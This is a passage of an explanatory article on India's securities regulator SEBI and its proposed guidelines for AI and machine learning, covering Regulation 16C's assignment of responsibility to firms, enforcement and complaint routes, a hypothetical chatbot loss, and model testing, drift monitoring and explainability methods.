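# SEBI's proposed guidelines for the use of AI in India's securities markets

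## What has SEBI proposed, and where does the proposal stand?

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) regulates the markets where Indian companies raise money by selling shares and bonds, and where investors trade them. Its *Guidelines for Responsible Usage of AI/ML in Indian Securities Markets* (hereafter "the 2025 paper"), a consultation paper dated 20 June 2025, proposes principles for how the firms SEBI supervises should use artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which a program learns from examples. The principles are still a proposal. SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said on 14 November 2026 that detailed guidelines would come soon, but no final text had been found by early December 2026.

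SEBI gets its powers from a 1992 act of Parliament. In *SEBI's New Consultation Procedure for Making Regulations*, the legal scholar Umakanth Varottil (2025) likened it to a miniature state because it writes the rules, enforces them and judges those who break them. SEBI regulates a few broad groups of firms. Stock exchanges run the trading, clearing corporations make sure buyers and sellers deliver what they owe, and depositories hold securities in electronic form. SEBI calls these market infrastructure institutions. Intermediaries, such as brokers, investment advisers and portfolio managers, deal directly with investors. Mutual funds pool many people's savings and invest them together. The term "regulated entity" covers all of these.

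Many people depend on such firms. The National Stock Exchange (NSE) reported 13.7 crore (137 million) registered investors in September 2026, spread over more than 99% of India's postal codes, according to an executive quoted by Business Today. In August Pandey had given a somewhat higher figure for the whole country, about 14.9 crore (149 million), according to The Tribune's *SEBI to soon issue AI/ML guidelines for capital markets, mandate human oversight* (2026). In the same remarks, he put the value of the stock market at around 132% of India's GDP and mutual fund assets at about 86 trillion rupees. More than a fifth of those fund assets came through plans that savers pay into at regular intervals.

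### How SEBI turns a proposal into a rule

A regulator publishes a consultation paper, which is not binding, to get comments on a rule before making it. Varottil counted 165 SEBI consultation papers in the two years from January 2023. If SEBI goes ahead after a consultation, it can issue a regulation or a circular, and the choice affects how much the public learns about the decision.

A regulation is law that SEBI's board makes under powers from Parliament. In February 2025, SEBI (2025) set out the steps for making one in a short set of regulations. The department in charge must publish a draft, name the statutory provision that permits it and state its purpose. The public then normally has at least 21 days to comment, and the department must publish its reasons for rejecting comments. The board receives the comments or a summary of them, along with the department's remarks, when it considers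 the proposal for a decision. The chairperson may shorten or skip the consultation if holding it would defeat the regulation's purpose, but the board must be told.

An earlier rule on AI followed much the same process. SEBI consulted the public on who should be responsible for AI tools, and its staff put the proposal to the board in December 2024. The resulting Regulation 16C has been in force since February 2025 and makes regulated entities solely responsible for the AI tools they use.

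A circular is a lighter instrument, an instruction that SEBI addresses to particular classes of firm, often to fill in details that a regulation has left open. King, Stubb & Kasiva's *Capital Markets Newsletter* (2026) describes a recent case. SEBI's 2024 regulations for companies that design stock indices applied only to providers of "significant" indices, but SEBI had yet to specify how large an index had to be to qualify. It did so in a circular of 5 May 2026, which defines an index as significant if the mutual funds tracking it have daily average assets of more than 200 billion rupees over a set period. SEBI issued the circular under its general powers in section 11(1) of the 1992 act. It took effect the same day, although index providers had six months to register.

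The procedure that SEBI adopted in 2025 applies to regulations and does not mention circulars. If SEBI issues the AI guidelines as a circular, the procedure does not require it to explain why it rejected a comment. SEBI could still choose to do so, but Varottil found that it had rarely, if ever, published a response to comments before 2025. By contrast, the US Securities and Exchange Commission tends to post the comments it receives in their original form, and the Singapore Exchange publishes papers that explain how it dealt with them.

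Pandey has spoken only of "guidelines", which leaves the legal form open. The 2025 paper points towards a circular. It allowed 21 days for comments, the normal minimum for a regulation, but it contained no draft regulation and cited no statutory provision. To make the principles into a regulation, SEBI would ordinarily have to publish a draft and consult again. This is not a strong inference, since the procedure also provides that departing from the prescribed steps does not by itself invalidate a regulation.

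Varottil also criticised the 2025 procedure for not requiring a regulatory impact assessment, a structured comparison of a rule's costs and benefits. In the AI proposal, for example, SEBI asked brokers and funds of every size to comment on testing, record-keeping and audit duties without estimating what those duties would cost them.

### Where the 2025 paper came from

Before it proposed guidelines, SEBI had issued circulars requiring exchanges, clearing corporations, depositories, intermediaries and mutual funds to report the AI and ML systems they used or offered. It wanted to build an inventory and prepare for any future policy. SEBI then set up a working group to study good practice in India and abroad, prepare guidelines and address concerns about the technology. Exchanges, brokers and mutual funds explained to the group how they used AI. The group's report went to SEBI's Committee on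 Financial and Regulatory Technologies. SEBI based the paper on the group's recommendations, the committee's suggestions, further talks with market participants and internal discussions.

The group studied several documents, including seven principles for responsible AI that NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published in 2021. SEBI's paper draws much more heavily on a report by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators. Several passages follow the report's six recommended measures almost word for word, including those on senior managers' responsibility for models, testing models away from the live market, and contracts with outside suppliers. IOSCO finished the report in September 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, so most of SEBI's principles rest on thinking about an older generation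 of trading and risk models. SEBI's paper covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, mainly in an annex that lists six risks and possible controls for each.

The paper defines AI and ML broadly. For AI, SEBI borrowed the computer scientist John McCarthy's phrase, "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines", and explained it as the study of methods for making computers mimic human decisions to solve problems. It also used a definition from India's 2018 national AI strategy, which describes AI as a group of technologies that let machines sense, comprehend and act. The paper treats ML as a subset of AI in which programs learn the rules for a task from many examples, instead of developers writing out each rule. SEBI adds in a footnote that "model" can also mean an application, an algorithm, a tool or a technique.

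These definitions are wide and clearly cover both a chatbot built on a large language model and a simple statistical program that flags odd trades. It is less clear whether they cover a program that follows fixed rules written by a person. Such a program is not ML, but it may well imitate a human decision, and SEBI did not distinguish it from AI.

### What Indian firms told SEBI they use AI for

Exchanges told the working group that they use AI and ML to watch for suspicious trading, strengthen cybersecurity, analyse social media and find patterns in large amounts of data. They also run chatbots to help their member firms and automate some of the data entry that members' compliance requires.

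Brokers had the widest range of uses for AI. They use it to process identity documents, open accounts and look for signs of money laundering. They also use it to recommend products, carry out orders and estimate which customers are likely to buy which product. Mutual funds mentioned customer-service chatbots, cybersecurity, surveillance and sorting customers into groups.

Much of this is back-office work, where a mistake would waste the firm's time or embarrass it, but an error in recommending a product or executing an order can affect the customer's money. Mutual funds did not describe choosing investments as a main use, although SEBI elsewhere gives portfolio management as an example of a use that affects clients. The list is limited evidence because it covers only the main uses that firms chose to present, as of 2025 or earlier. SEBI also did not publish how many firms described each use,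 even though its reporting circulars were meant to build such an inventory.

SEBI also uses AI itself to monitor intermediaries' advertisements and analyse compliance reports, according to Business Standard's *Sebi studies domestic AI model to make regulatory tools cheaper, safer* (20 November 2026).

### The five principles

The first principle, model governance, would require each firm to put a skilled internal team and a technically competent senior manager in charge of its models throughout their working life, and would make the firm responsible for AI services it buys from others. Under the second, disclosure to investors, a firm would tell customers when it uses AI/ML in ways that may directly affect them, and explain the product's purpose, risks, limitations, accuracy and charges in language they can understand. Under the third, testing, firms would test each model away from the live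 market in both calm and stressed conditions, run it on live data before launch, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Under the fourth, fairness, models should not favour one group of clients over another, and firms should check their data for bias and remove any they find. The last, data privacy and cybersecurity, calls for a clear policy on both, lawful handling of investors' personal data, and reports to SEBI and other authorities about technical glitches and breaches.

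SEBI proposed a shorter list of duties for tools that do not directly affect customers, such as those for internal compliance or surveillance. It called this a "regulatory lite framework".

### From the paper to the announcement of November 2026

The paper came out on 20 June 2025. Rediff's *Sebi Proposes AI/ML Guidelines for Securities Markets*, a news-agency report from the same day, summarized its main points and gave 11 July 2025 as the deadline for comments.

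Pandey returned to the subject at least three times in 2026. In *Navigating Volatility in a New World Order*, a speech on 12 June at a conference held by the business channel ET NOW, he listed opacity, bias, data protection, cybersecurity and accountability as the risks of AI (Pandey, 2026). He promised that SEBI "will issue detailed guidelines" on responsible use, and added that it would work IOSCO's AI supervisory toolkit into its strategy for regulated entities. The 2025 paper does not mention this toolkit, so the final guidelines may contain material on which SEBI has not consulted.

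On 19 August Pandey told a capital markets conference in Mumbai that the guidelines would come "shortly". The Tribune reported him as saying that they would take a tiered approach and require data controls, human involvement in AI decisions and a kill switch, which stops an automated system at once. Requiring a kill switch is a small change from the 2025 paper, which mentions kill switches only in an annex of possible controls that firms "may refer" to. If Pandey's wording was deliberate, SEBI has since decided to make at least one of those controls compulsory.

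The third statement came on Saturday 14 November, when Pandey opened SEBI's pavilion at the India International Trade Fair. He said detailed guidelines would come soon and would cover disclosure, the accountability of regulated entities and human oversight of critical decisions. Mint (2026) reported the same three elements and did not mention tiers or kill switches, but a short news item about remarks at a trade fair is poor evidence that SEBI has dropped either.

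SEBI announced that Saturday in November 2026 that guidelines were on their way. Its consultation paper was by then almost 17 months old, but some coverage made it look new. Business Standard's *Sebi plans AI guardrails for capital markets, focus on investor protection* (2026) stated in its sub-headline that SEBI had "floated a consultation paper", without giving a date. The body of the article dates the paper to June 2025, but a reader who saw only the top of the article or a search summary could easily conclude that SEBI had just published it.

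On 20 November Pandey said a SEBI committee was studying whether market participants could jointly build an AI model under domestic governance, mainly so that smaller firms could afford AI-based regulatory tools. The committee would also consider what guardrails the technology needs, such as those against hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with apparent confidence. Business Standard quoted him as saying this work was in its "initial stages". It appears to be a separate project from the guidelines, and Pandey did not say the guidelines would have to wait for it.

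Pandey said "shortly" in August and "soon" later, but the reports give no date on either occasion. A day after his remarks about the domestic model, Business Today still described the framework as proposed and said its effect on investors would depend on the final text. No official summary of the comments on the 2025 paper had come to light by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot tell which of the proposed duties the industry opposed, or whether SEBI made concessions on any of them.

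## Who already answers for an AI tool's mistakes?

Under Regulation 16C, a firm that uses an AI tool is responsible for the tool's mistakes, even if it bought the tool from someone else. SEBI enforces that responsibility by disciplining the firm, but a customer who loses money on the tool's advice still has to bring a claim and prove it to recover the money.

### From an inventory to a rule

SEBI began by asking firms which AI systems they had. Its *Reporting for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) applications and systems* (2019), a circular of 4 January, required stockbrokers and depository participants (the firms through which investors hold their accounts with a depository) to report their AI and ML systems every quarter. On 31 January SEBI sent a circular of the same name to exchanges, clearing corporations and depositories. In a 9 May circular, it told mutual funds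 to report through the Association of Mutual Funds in India, a trade body that had to keep their answers confidential.

On the brokers' form, SEBI asked whether a system placed orders, managed portfolios or gave advice, what the firm claimed for it, and whether an outside vendor had helped build it. SEBI has therefore been asking about vendors since 2019. It also asked what safeguards would prevent "abnormal behavior", but set no standard for the answer. Its main demand beyond reporting was about advertising: SEBI wrote that "most AI / ML systems are black boxes" whose behaviour is hard to quantify, and warned firms not to misrepresent the financial benefits of such products.

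The inventory had a gap because SEBI addressed none of the three circulars to investment advisers, even though it gave robo-advisers, programs that recommend investments automatically, as its example of the growing use of AI. A broker that ran a robo-adviser had to report it, but a firm registered only as an adviser did not, at least under these circulars.

SEBI attached a list of technologies to the form, including chatbots, neural networks, decision trees and systems that adjust their own parameters from feedback. The list also includes systems that use statistical methods "instead of procedural algorithms", which suggests that SEBI did not mean to count ordinary software that follows fixed steps. The 2019 list is clearer on that point than the 2025 paper, but its last category, any system that maintains a knowledge base, could include a set of rules that somebody typed in.

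SEBI's *Proposed amendments with respect to assigning responsibility*, a consultation paper of 13 November 2024, proposed making firms "solely responsible for all the consequences" of using AI and allowed 15 days for comments. SEBI's staff then put the proposal to its board in a memorandum, *Assigning responsibility for the use of artificial intelligence tools*. They argued that the duty would make firms take AI more seriously and would protect investors. By then, exchanges and other market infrastructure institutions had told SEBI that they used generative AI to review documents, orders and reports. SEBI removed the public's comments and its own analysis of them from the published memorandum, citing confidentiality, so outsiders cannot tell whether brokers or software vendors objected.

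SEBI's board approved the proposal at its 208th meeting in December 2024, according to *Regulated Entities Responsible for Output of AI Usage*, a note by the law firm Fox Mandal. SEBI then issued three sets of amendments dated 6 February 2025. The *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Intermediaries) (Amendment) Regulations, 2025* added Regulation 16C. The *Securities Contracts (Regulation) (Stock Exchanges and Clearing Corporations) (Amendment) Regulations, 2025* added a parallel clause, Regulation 39B, for exchanges and clearing corporations. The *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Depositories and Participants) (Amendment) Regulations, 2025* added Regulation 82AA for depositories.

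All three clauses took effect when the official gazette published them on 10 February. A proviso brought the depositories' AI clause into force at once, but the changes to their fees started on 1 April 2025, the date Fox Mandal gives for the depositories' amendments.

### What Regulation 16C covers

The regulation applies to "any person regulated by the Board", meaning SEBI. The *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Intermediaries) Regulations, 2008* (2008), the general rulebook for intermediaries that now contains 16C, defines the phrase. It covers everyone registered under section 12 of the 1992 act, such as brokers and investment advisers, along with the companies that manage mutual funds, alternative investment funds, and infrastructure and real estate investment trusts. The parallel clauses cover market infrastructure institutions in almost the same words. Neither the definition nor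 the parallel clauses include a software company that sells a chatbot to a broker.

A firm is responsible for the privacy, security and integrity of data about investors and other stakeholders at every stage of processing, including data it holds for others in a fiduciary capacity. If a vendor's server leaks clients' identity documents, the firm that sent them there has to answer to SEBI.

The firm is also responsible for any output that "it relies upon or deals with". SEBI's draft of November 2024 did not specify who had to rely on the output or deal with it, so a client who acted on a chatbot's answer would have fitted the description. After the consultation, SEBI changed the wording to refer to the firm itself. A firm might now argue that it neither relied upon nor dealt with a chatbot's answer to a client if no employee saw it.

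That argument looks weak. The regulation's definition of an AI tool expressly includes systems that a firm offers to investors, and it would make little sense to include them and then excuse the firm for the output investors receive. Still, the regulation omits the consultation paper's phrase "all the consequences", so the final rule is somewhat narrower than the aim SEBI first announced.

The last responsibility under 16C is compliance with applicable laws. (SEBI's consolidated copy of the rulebook misprints "for the compliance", the wording in the 2025 amendment, as "or the compliance".) On its face this adds little, since a broker already had to obey securities law whatever tools or staff it relied on. But under 16C a firm can no longer tell SEBI that the vendor is responsible for a breach because the vendor wrote the software.

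The rule applies "irrespective of the scale and scenario of adoption". A two-person advisory firm with a subscription chatbot has the same responsibility as a broker with millions of accounts, and a firm has the same responsibility in a trial with fifty clients as in a full launch.

The definition of an AI tool is equally broad. It "may include" any application, program or executable system that the firm offers to investors or uses internally, provided that the firm presents it as part of a public product or uses it for compliance, management or other business purposes. This wording does not distinguish AI from other software. The 2024 draft would have tied the rule to technologies that SEBI had specified as AI and ML, but SEBI dropped that requirement. The text therefore offers little support to a firm that wants to argue its program is too simple to count as AI. Even if the firm won, it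 would gain little, because the ordinary duties of a regulated firm would still apply.

### What SEBI can do to a firm

Regulation 16C lets SEBI take whatever action it sees fit over a violation, including action under Chapter V of the same rulebook, which sets out how SEBI disciplines registered firms. An official serves a notice on the firm, which has up to 21 days to reply, and then recommends an outcome. The official can recommend a censure, which is the mildest penalty, or that SEBI suspend or cancel the firm's registration, stop it taking on new business for a time, close one of its branches for a time or bar one of its officers from the industry. A second official then gives the firm up to 21 days to respond and makes the order. Each official is supposed to try to finish within 120 days. A case that used all of these periods would last more than nine months from the first notice, not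 counting the investigation before it.

SEBI can also impose fines under the 1992 act. The ruling in *Bakil Singh Vs Securities And Exchange Board Of India* describes section 15HB as a residuary clause, which applies when someone breaks a SEBI rule that has no specific penalty in the act. A breach of 16C would probably fall under this clause. India Code, the government's online collection of statutes, lists section 11B as the power "to issue directions and levy penalty". That section also allows SEBI to make a wrongdoer hand over a wrongful gain.

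Regulation 16C, the rule for intermediaries, states the consequences of a violation most clearly because it includes an enforcement provision that Regulations 39B and 82AA do not repeat. The omission probably matters little, since SEBI has general powers over exchanges and depositories.

Regulation 16C makes a firm responsible for its tools' output but does not require that output to be correct, so a chatbot's wrong answer is not obviously a violation in itself. The more natural reading is that SEBI would first identify a breach of some other duty, such as the duty to give suitable advice or to protect clients' data, and then use 16C to hold the firm responsible for that breach.

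No SEBI order enforcing Regulation 16C had come to light by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of how well firms comply, because the rule was less than two years old, the disciplinary process is slow, and SEBI may prefer to charge a firm with the underlying breach without mentioning AI. Without such an order, nobody yet knows how SEBI or an appeal tribunal would interpret the phrases "solely responsible" and "deals with".

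### Vendors in the 2025 paper

SEBI restated the rule for vendors in paragraph 5.1(e) of the 2025 paper. A vendor's services would count as the regulated firm's own, and the firm would have to make sure they comply with the law. The firm should also have a contract that defines what the vendor does, how the firm will measure the vendor's performance and what remedies the firm has if that performance is poor.

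The IOSCO wording that SEBI adapted here wanted the contract to clarify "the responsibility of the service provider". SEBI left that phrase out and added the sentence that treats the vendor's service as the firm's own. A contract may still give the firm a claim against its vendor, but the firm could not use it to make SEBI or a client pursue the vendor instead.

SEBI's proposed "regulatory lite framework", a lighter tier for tools that do not directly affect customers, leaves out paragraph 5.1(e), which would require a detailed vendor contract. A broker that bought a surveillance tool would therefore be exempt from that requirement, but it would still be responsible for the tool under Regulation 16C, which has no lighter tier.

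The paper also warns, under the letter F in its annex of risks, that firms "might attempt to avoid liability" for compliance lapses and investor losses by attributing them to AI systems. Regulation 16C had already ruled out that defence before SEBI published the paper. A related problem within firms is that a decision may have passed through so many systems that no employee feels answerable for it. To address this, the annex suggests that firms test systems in a regulatory sandbox (a controlled trial supervised by a regulator), train staff in the compliance risks, have people review what the AI produces, and name someone who is accountable for decisions made with AI.

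Pandey maintained this position in August 2026, saying that every regulated entity "remains fully responsible" for its AI tools, whether it developed or procured them, according to IANS's *AI use by SEBI-regulated entities remains their responsibility for using tools* (2026).

### How a customer could get money back

Being responsible for an AI tool's mistakes is different from having to compensate investors, though professional commentary sometimes conflates the two. An article in Chartered Secretary (2026), a journal for company secretaries, described the regulated firm as "solely liable" under the 2025 paper's governance principle. In ordinary legal use, a liable firm may have to pay the person it has harmed. Regulation 16C uses the word "responsible", but it sets no measure of damages and gives the customer no procedure for claiming them. None of the penalties in Chapter V is paid to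 investors. Business Today made the same distinction in November 2026, reporting that an investor's compensation would depend on the firm's regulatory duties, how it came to make the recommendation, and whether there was misconduct or negligence.

In its 2025 paper, SEBI proposed that complaints about AI go through its existing system, which for most customers means SCORES, its online complaints platform. SCORES automatically forwards a complaint to the firm, which has 21 days to respond, as Business Standard (2025) reported. A dissatisfied customer then has 15 days to ask for a review by a designated body, and 15 days after that body's report to ask for a second review. SEBI examines the matter itself only at the second review, according to Outlook Business' *Sebi Resolves Over 5,500 Investor Complaints in May via SCORES Platform*.

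The alternative is online dispute resolution, in which an independent conciliator tries to broker a settlement and, if that fails, an arbitrator can decide the case. This suits a disputed loss better because an arbitrator can hear both sides on the facts and set an amount. When a customer chooses it, SEBI counts the SCORES complaint as disposed of. A figure such as 5,500 complaints resolved in a month therefore includes people who have only moved their dispute elsewhere, and it does not show how many complainants recovered money.

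SEBI has one strong way to press a firm to deal with a complaint. Under Union of India's *Section 15C in The Securities and Exchange Board of India Act, 1992* (1992), an intermediary that ignores SEBI's written call to redress a grievance faces a penalty of at least 1 lakh rupees (100,000), which can rise by up to 1 lakh for each day of delay. Imposing the penalty does not settle how much the customer has lost, and section 15C does not direct the money to the customer.

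To win compensation, a customer would generally have to show that the firm owed a duty, that it broke the duty, and that the breach caused a loss of a specific amount. Regulation 16C helps mainly with proving the breach, because the firm cannot defend itself by blaming the vendor's model. The customer needs evidence for the rest, and the firm holds most of it. The 2025 paper would require firms to keep a model's inputs and outputs for at least five years, with logs detailed enough to reconstruct what happened, but it would give customers no right to see these records. Having a saved copy of the conversation would therefore put a customer in a much better position.

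### A chatbot and a loss of ₹2 lakh

Suppose a registered investment adviser licenses a chatbot from a software company and puts it on its website. A client tells the chatbot that she has ₹10 lakh, will need it in two years to buy a flat and cannot afford to lose it. The chatbot recommends a fund that invests in small companies. She invests the money, the fund falls by 20%, and she sells at a loss of ₹2 lakh.

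SEBI's suitability rule forbids an intermediary to recommend a security to a client who may rely on the advice unless the intermediary "has reasonable grounds to believe that the recommendation is suitable". SEBI brings most chapters of this rulebook into force for one class of firm at a time. The example assumes that this duty or an equivalent one binds investment advisers, but a lawyer would have to check. The adviser would need grounds other than the chatbot's confidence, such as test results showing that the chatbot matched products to clients' needs, or a record that an employee had reviewed the recommendation. If it has neither, it has probably broken the rule, and 16C prevents it from passing responsibility for the breach to the vendor.

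The client complains through SCORES. If everyone uses the full time allowed, including about ten days for the designated body, roughly two months pass before SEBI looks at the case. SEBI could then open disciplinary proceedings and censure the adviser or suspend its registration. It could also order disgorgement, which means making the adviser give up what it gained from the wrongdoing. If the adviser earned ₹5,000 in fees from this client, that would be about ₹5,000, far less than her loss.

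She would do better to take the claim itself to online dispute resolution, where the adviser would probably contest the amount. If share and bond prices both fell that year, and a cautious fund suited to her needs would have lost ₹50,000, the adviser could say that its bad advice caused only ₹1.5 lakh of the loss. If a safe deposit would have earned her ₹60,000 instead, she could argue for more than ₹2 lakh. If she had ignored the chatbot and bought her fund on a friend's tip, she would have no claim based on the chatbot's advice, however poor it was.

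SEBI cannot discipline the vendor under Regulation 16C, because the vendor is not a regulated entity. The vendor's risk comes from its contract with the adviser. If the contract promised that the chatbot would respect clients' stated limits, the adviser could claim its loss back. But if the contract capped the vendor's liability at one year's licence fee of ₹50,000, an adviser that had paid the client the full ₹2 lakh would recover ₹50,000 and bear the other ₹1.5 lakh itself.

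Regulation 16A, in force since August 2024, bars regulated firms from associating with anyone who gives advice on securities "directly or indirectly" without SEBI's permission, and SEBI counts the interaction of two firms' computer systems as an association. If the chatbot's recommendations were the vendor's advice, the adviser might break this rule just by connecting the chatbot to its website. Paragraph 5.1(e) of the 2025 paper suggests that they are not, since it treats the vendor's service as the adviser's own. That reading fits better with 16C, which provides for firms' use of third-party tools, because it would be odd for a neighbouring rule to ban many of those tools. It would help if the final guidelines settled the question.

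### When the vendor hides its model

Sole responsibility for an AI tool's mistakes can seem unfair to a firm that could neither inspect the tool nor predict its behaviour. The AI company may treat its model and training data as trade secrets, and it may update the model without telling its customers. SEBI itself describes most AI systems as black boxes, which supports the complaint. *SEBI's Framework on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools*, a legal commentary from Chambers and Partners, warns that onerous rules could hinder the growth and use of AI in India, but gives no example of a firm that gave up a tool for this reason.

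One argument for the rule is that it protects the client, who knows even less about the model than the firm does. The firm chose the tool, earns money from it and could have declined to use it. If SEBI divided the responsibility, the firm and the vendor could each blame the other while the client waited. If the firm has to answer first, the client has only one party to pursue, and the two businesses can divide the cost through warranties, indemnities (promises to cover the other side's losses) and insurance.

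This reply is persuasive on behalf of clients, but it works better for large firms than for small ones. A large broker can negotiate an indemnity and a right to inspect the vendor's test results. A small adviser usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms, including the cap on liability, and an indemnity from a start-up is worth little if the start-up fails. Even with a good contract, the vendor can only repay money, and if SEBI suspends the adviser's registration, the adviser has to stop working. A small firm's best protection is to limit what the chatbot may recommend and to test it on realistic client questions before launch, which it can do without seeing the model's code.

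## What would firms have to do to govern and test their models?

Under the 2025 paper, a firm would have to assign skilled staff and a senior manager to oversee each AI model, test the model before and after launch, and keep records of what it did. Most of this is ordinary good practice for statistical models. The duties suit large language models, the systems behind chatbots, less well because their output can change between identical requests and nobody can fully explain it.

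Suppose a hypothetical broker has an app that recommends mutual funds. The broker's staff built a scoring model that rates from 0 to 100 how well a share fund would suit each client, based on the client's age, income, savings and years until they need the money. A language model rented from an AI company then picks a fund from an approved list and writes the client a short message with reasons. Because these recommendations directly affect customers, the broker would owe the full set of duties rather than the lighter tier.

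### Who looks after the model

The broker's internal team would document how staff developed and validated each model, number its versions and keep the ability to replay past decisions. If a client complains in March about a recommendation from October, and the broker has updated the scoring model twice since then, it would need the October version to show how she got her score.

A senior manager with technical knowledge would oversee all this work. SEBI made the role somewhat weaker than in the IOSCO measures it adapted. It left out the senior sign-off that IOSCO wanted for a model's first launch and substantial updates. IOSCO also wanted a firm's compliance and risk staff to be able to challenge its algorithms. SEBI instead gave the job of challenging a model's results to the team that oversees the model, which in a small firm could be the two people who built it.

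An independent audit would partly make up for this. The auditors would have to be people who had no role in developing the model, and the firm would send their findings to SEBI, so managers could not quietly ignore a bad report. But the auditors could be employees of the firm, and SEBI did not specify how often audits should happen.

Some of the governance duties are too vague to audit. For example, SEBI wants models that are "sensitive to diverse cultural backgrounds and values". For the broker, that could mean writing messages in Tamil as well as English, or letting clients exclude certain industries on religious grounds. An auditor could not tell how much of this was enough.

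### Testing before launch

The broker would first test its models in a segregated environment, a copy of the system with no connection to client accounts. It could use data from a quiet year and from March 2020, when share prices fell sharply in the pandemic, to cover both calm and stressed markets. A scoring model trained on a long rise in prices may rate share funds as suitable for almost everyone. The test should show whether it still gives them a low score for a client who needs her money in two years.

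SEBI also recommends training models on datasets large enough to include rare, extreme events. It does not specify scenarios or a pass mark for stress tests, so a broker could choose a mild scenario and truthfully report that its model had passed.

The next step is shadow testing, which is not among IOSCO's six measures. The broker runs the new version on live data but only saves its recommendations to a file, while clients still see the old version's. Over two weeks, the broker might compare the two versions on 10,000 clients and find that they give different recommendations for 800. Staff could then review a sample of these and judge which version was right more often.

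Shadow testing catches problems that can go unnoticed with tidy test data, such as blank fields and misspelled answers. It cannot show how clients would react to the new recommendations, because no client sees them. It also sends real clients' details to the AI company before the new version has helped anyone, so the broker would need its privacy safeguards in place before the test.

The broker would also need a fallback plan in case a model failed. The simplest one is to stop recommending funds and show clients the full approved list. A broker that wanted to keep recommending funds could switch to a short set of fixed rules, or pass clients to human advisers if it had enough advisers.

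### Watching for drift

A model can get worse after launch even if nobody changes it. SEBI would require firms to monitor their models continuously because of this model drift, a change in a model's inputs or behaviour that makes its earlier test results unreliable. However, SEBI proposed no measure of drift and no level at which a firm must act. Mondaq's *SEBI's Consultation Paper And The Winds Of AI Governance* lists comparison with rule-based systems among the proposed ways to detect drift, but SEBI's paper does not include this requirement.

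The population stability index is a common industry check that is not part of the paper. The broker sorts clients into bands by score and compares the share of clients in each band with the share at launch. For each band, the broker multiplies (new share − old share) by ln(new share ÷ old share), where ln is the natural logarithm, and adds up the results.

| Score band | Share at launch | Share now | New − old | ln(new ÷ old) | Product |
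|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 35% | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.054 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 20% | 35% | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.084 |

The total is about 0.14, which is a moderate shift by a common rule of thumb (0.1 to 0.25). A figure below that range means little change, and one above it means a major shift. The broker should therefore find out why more clients are getting high scores.

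The index does not identify the cause. A rising market may have attracted younger clients who can afford more risk, in which case the scores could be right. Or a new sign-up form may have recorded annual income in a field that used to hold monthly income, making everyone look twelve times richer. The index can also stay at zero while the model gets worse. If a new tax made share funds a poor choice for some savers, the model would still give them the same scores, which would now be wrong.

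Some models keep learning from live data. SEBI wants firms to be able to switch between "manual feedback" and "auto feedback", terms it does not explain. The switch would probably let staff stop a model from learning automatically from its own results. This would be useful for a model that recommends funds and learns from clicks, because promoting a fund could bring it more clicks, which would lead the model to promote it even more.

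Firms would also have to share accuracy results with SEBI periodically. SEBI did not say how often, or what it meant by accuracy. If 5% of clients buy a certain fund, a model that predicts nobody will buy it is 95% accurate but identifies no buyers. Another possible measure, the share of clients who accept a recommendation, shows how persuasive it was. A regulator would care more about whether the fund suited the client, but that can take years to find out and has no agreed measure. Unless SEBI defines accuracy for each type of use, it will receive figures that it cannot compare between firms.

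### Keeping records and protecting client data

The proposed five-year minimum applies to a model's inputs and outputs, and SEBI set no separate period for keeping the detailed logs. India's central bank moved away from fixed periods in December 2026, when it dropped a proposed ten-year rule from its final guidance to lenders, according to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*.

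Five years of records would help the broker investigate complaints, but they would also attract thieves. They would include clients' incomes and savings, and perhaps what clients had typed about a divorce or an illness. SEBI wants each firm to have a general policy on privacy and cybersecurity, as well as rules on who owns the data, who may see it and how the firm encrypts it. Firms often mask data by replacing names and account numbers with codes, and the broker would have to record every request to reverse the masking.

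SEBI mostly relies on existing law to protect personal data, but doesn't name the statutes. It also relies on existing rules for reporting technical glitches and data breaches, which have changed since the paper came out. In May 2026 SEBI introduced a structured incident response mechanism, according to Business Standard. It follows a reporting template called FIRE from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

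It is unclear whether bad advice would count as an incident. If a broker's AI recommender ran smoothly for a week while steering retired clients into risky funds, the broker would have had no data breach and arguably no technical glitch. The final guidelines could require firms to report seriously harmful output as well.

### Explaining a score

SEBI wants firms to document the logic of their models so that outcomes are "explainable, traceable and repeatable". An outcome is explainable if a person can find out why the model produced it. It is traceable if someone can follow it back to the data and model version behind it, and repeatable if the same input produces the same output.

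The broker's scoring model can do well on all of these. If the broker saves the model version and the client's data, it can reproduce the score years later. Explaining the score is harder if the model is complex, but tools exist for this. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes three such tools.

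SHAP divides a prediction among the facts that went into it. Suppose the average client scores 50, one client scores 74, and the model uses only her age and the years until she needs the money. Knowing only the years would raise the expected score to 60, and knowing only her age would raise it to 56. The years contribute 10 points if SHAP adds that fact first (60 − 50) and 18 if it adds it second (74 − 56), so SHAP takes the average, 14. Her age contributes 6 points if added first or 14 if added second, for an average of 10. The two averages add up to the 24 points between her score and the average client's.

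LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a client's data and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple formula that roughly matches the model's results for similar clients. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the result, such as "the app would have recommended a share fund if you could have waited five years instead of two". Ordinary clients would probably find this kind of explanation the most useful, since they learn which fact mattered and can correct it if it is wrong.

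These explanations are approximations and can mislead. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation, and that a plausible explanation may not reflect the model's actual decision. There is also no accepted standard for checking whether an explanation is correct.

A firm can avoid some of this trouble by choosing a simpler model. A decision tree, for example, uses a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow. Item D in SEBI's annex of optional controls suggests addressing poor explainability with either interpretable models or explanation tools. Even simple models can become hard to follow, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules at once. They also suggest that regulators could make developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. That seems fair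 for a recommender with four inputs, where a complex model may gain very little.

### Why a language model's answers vary

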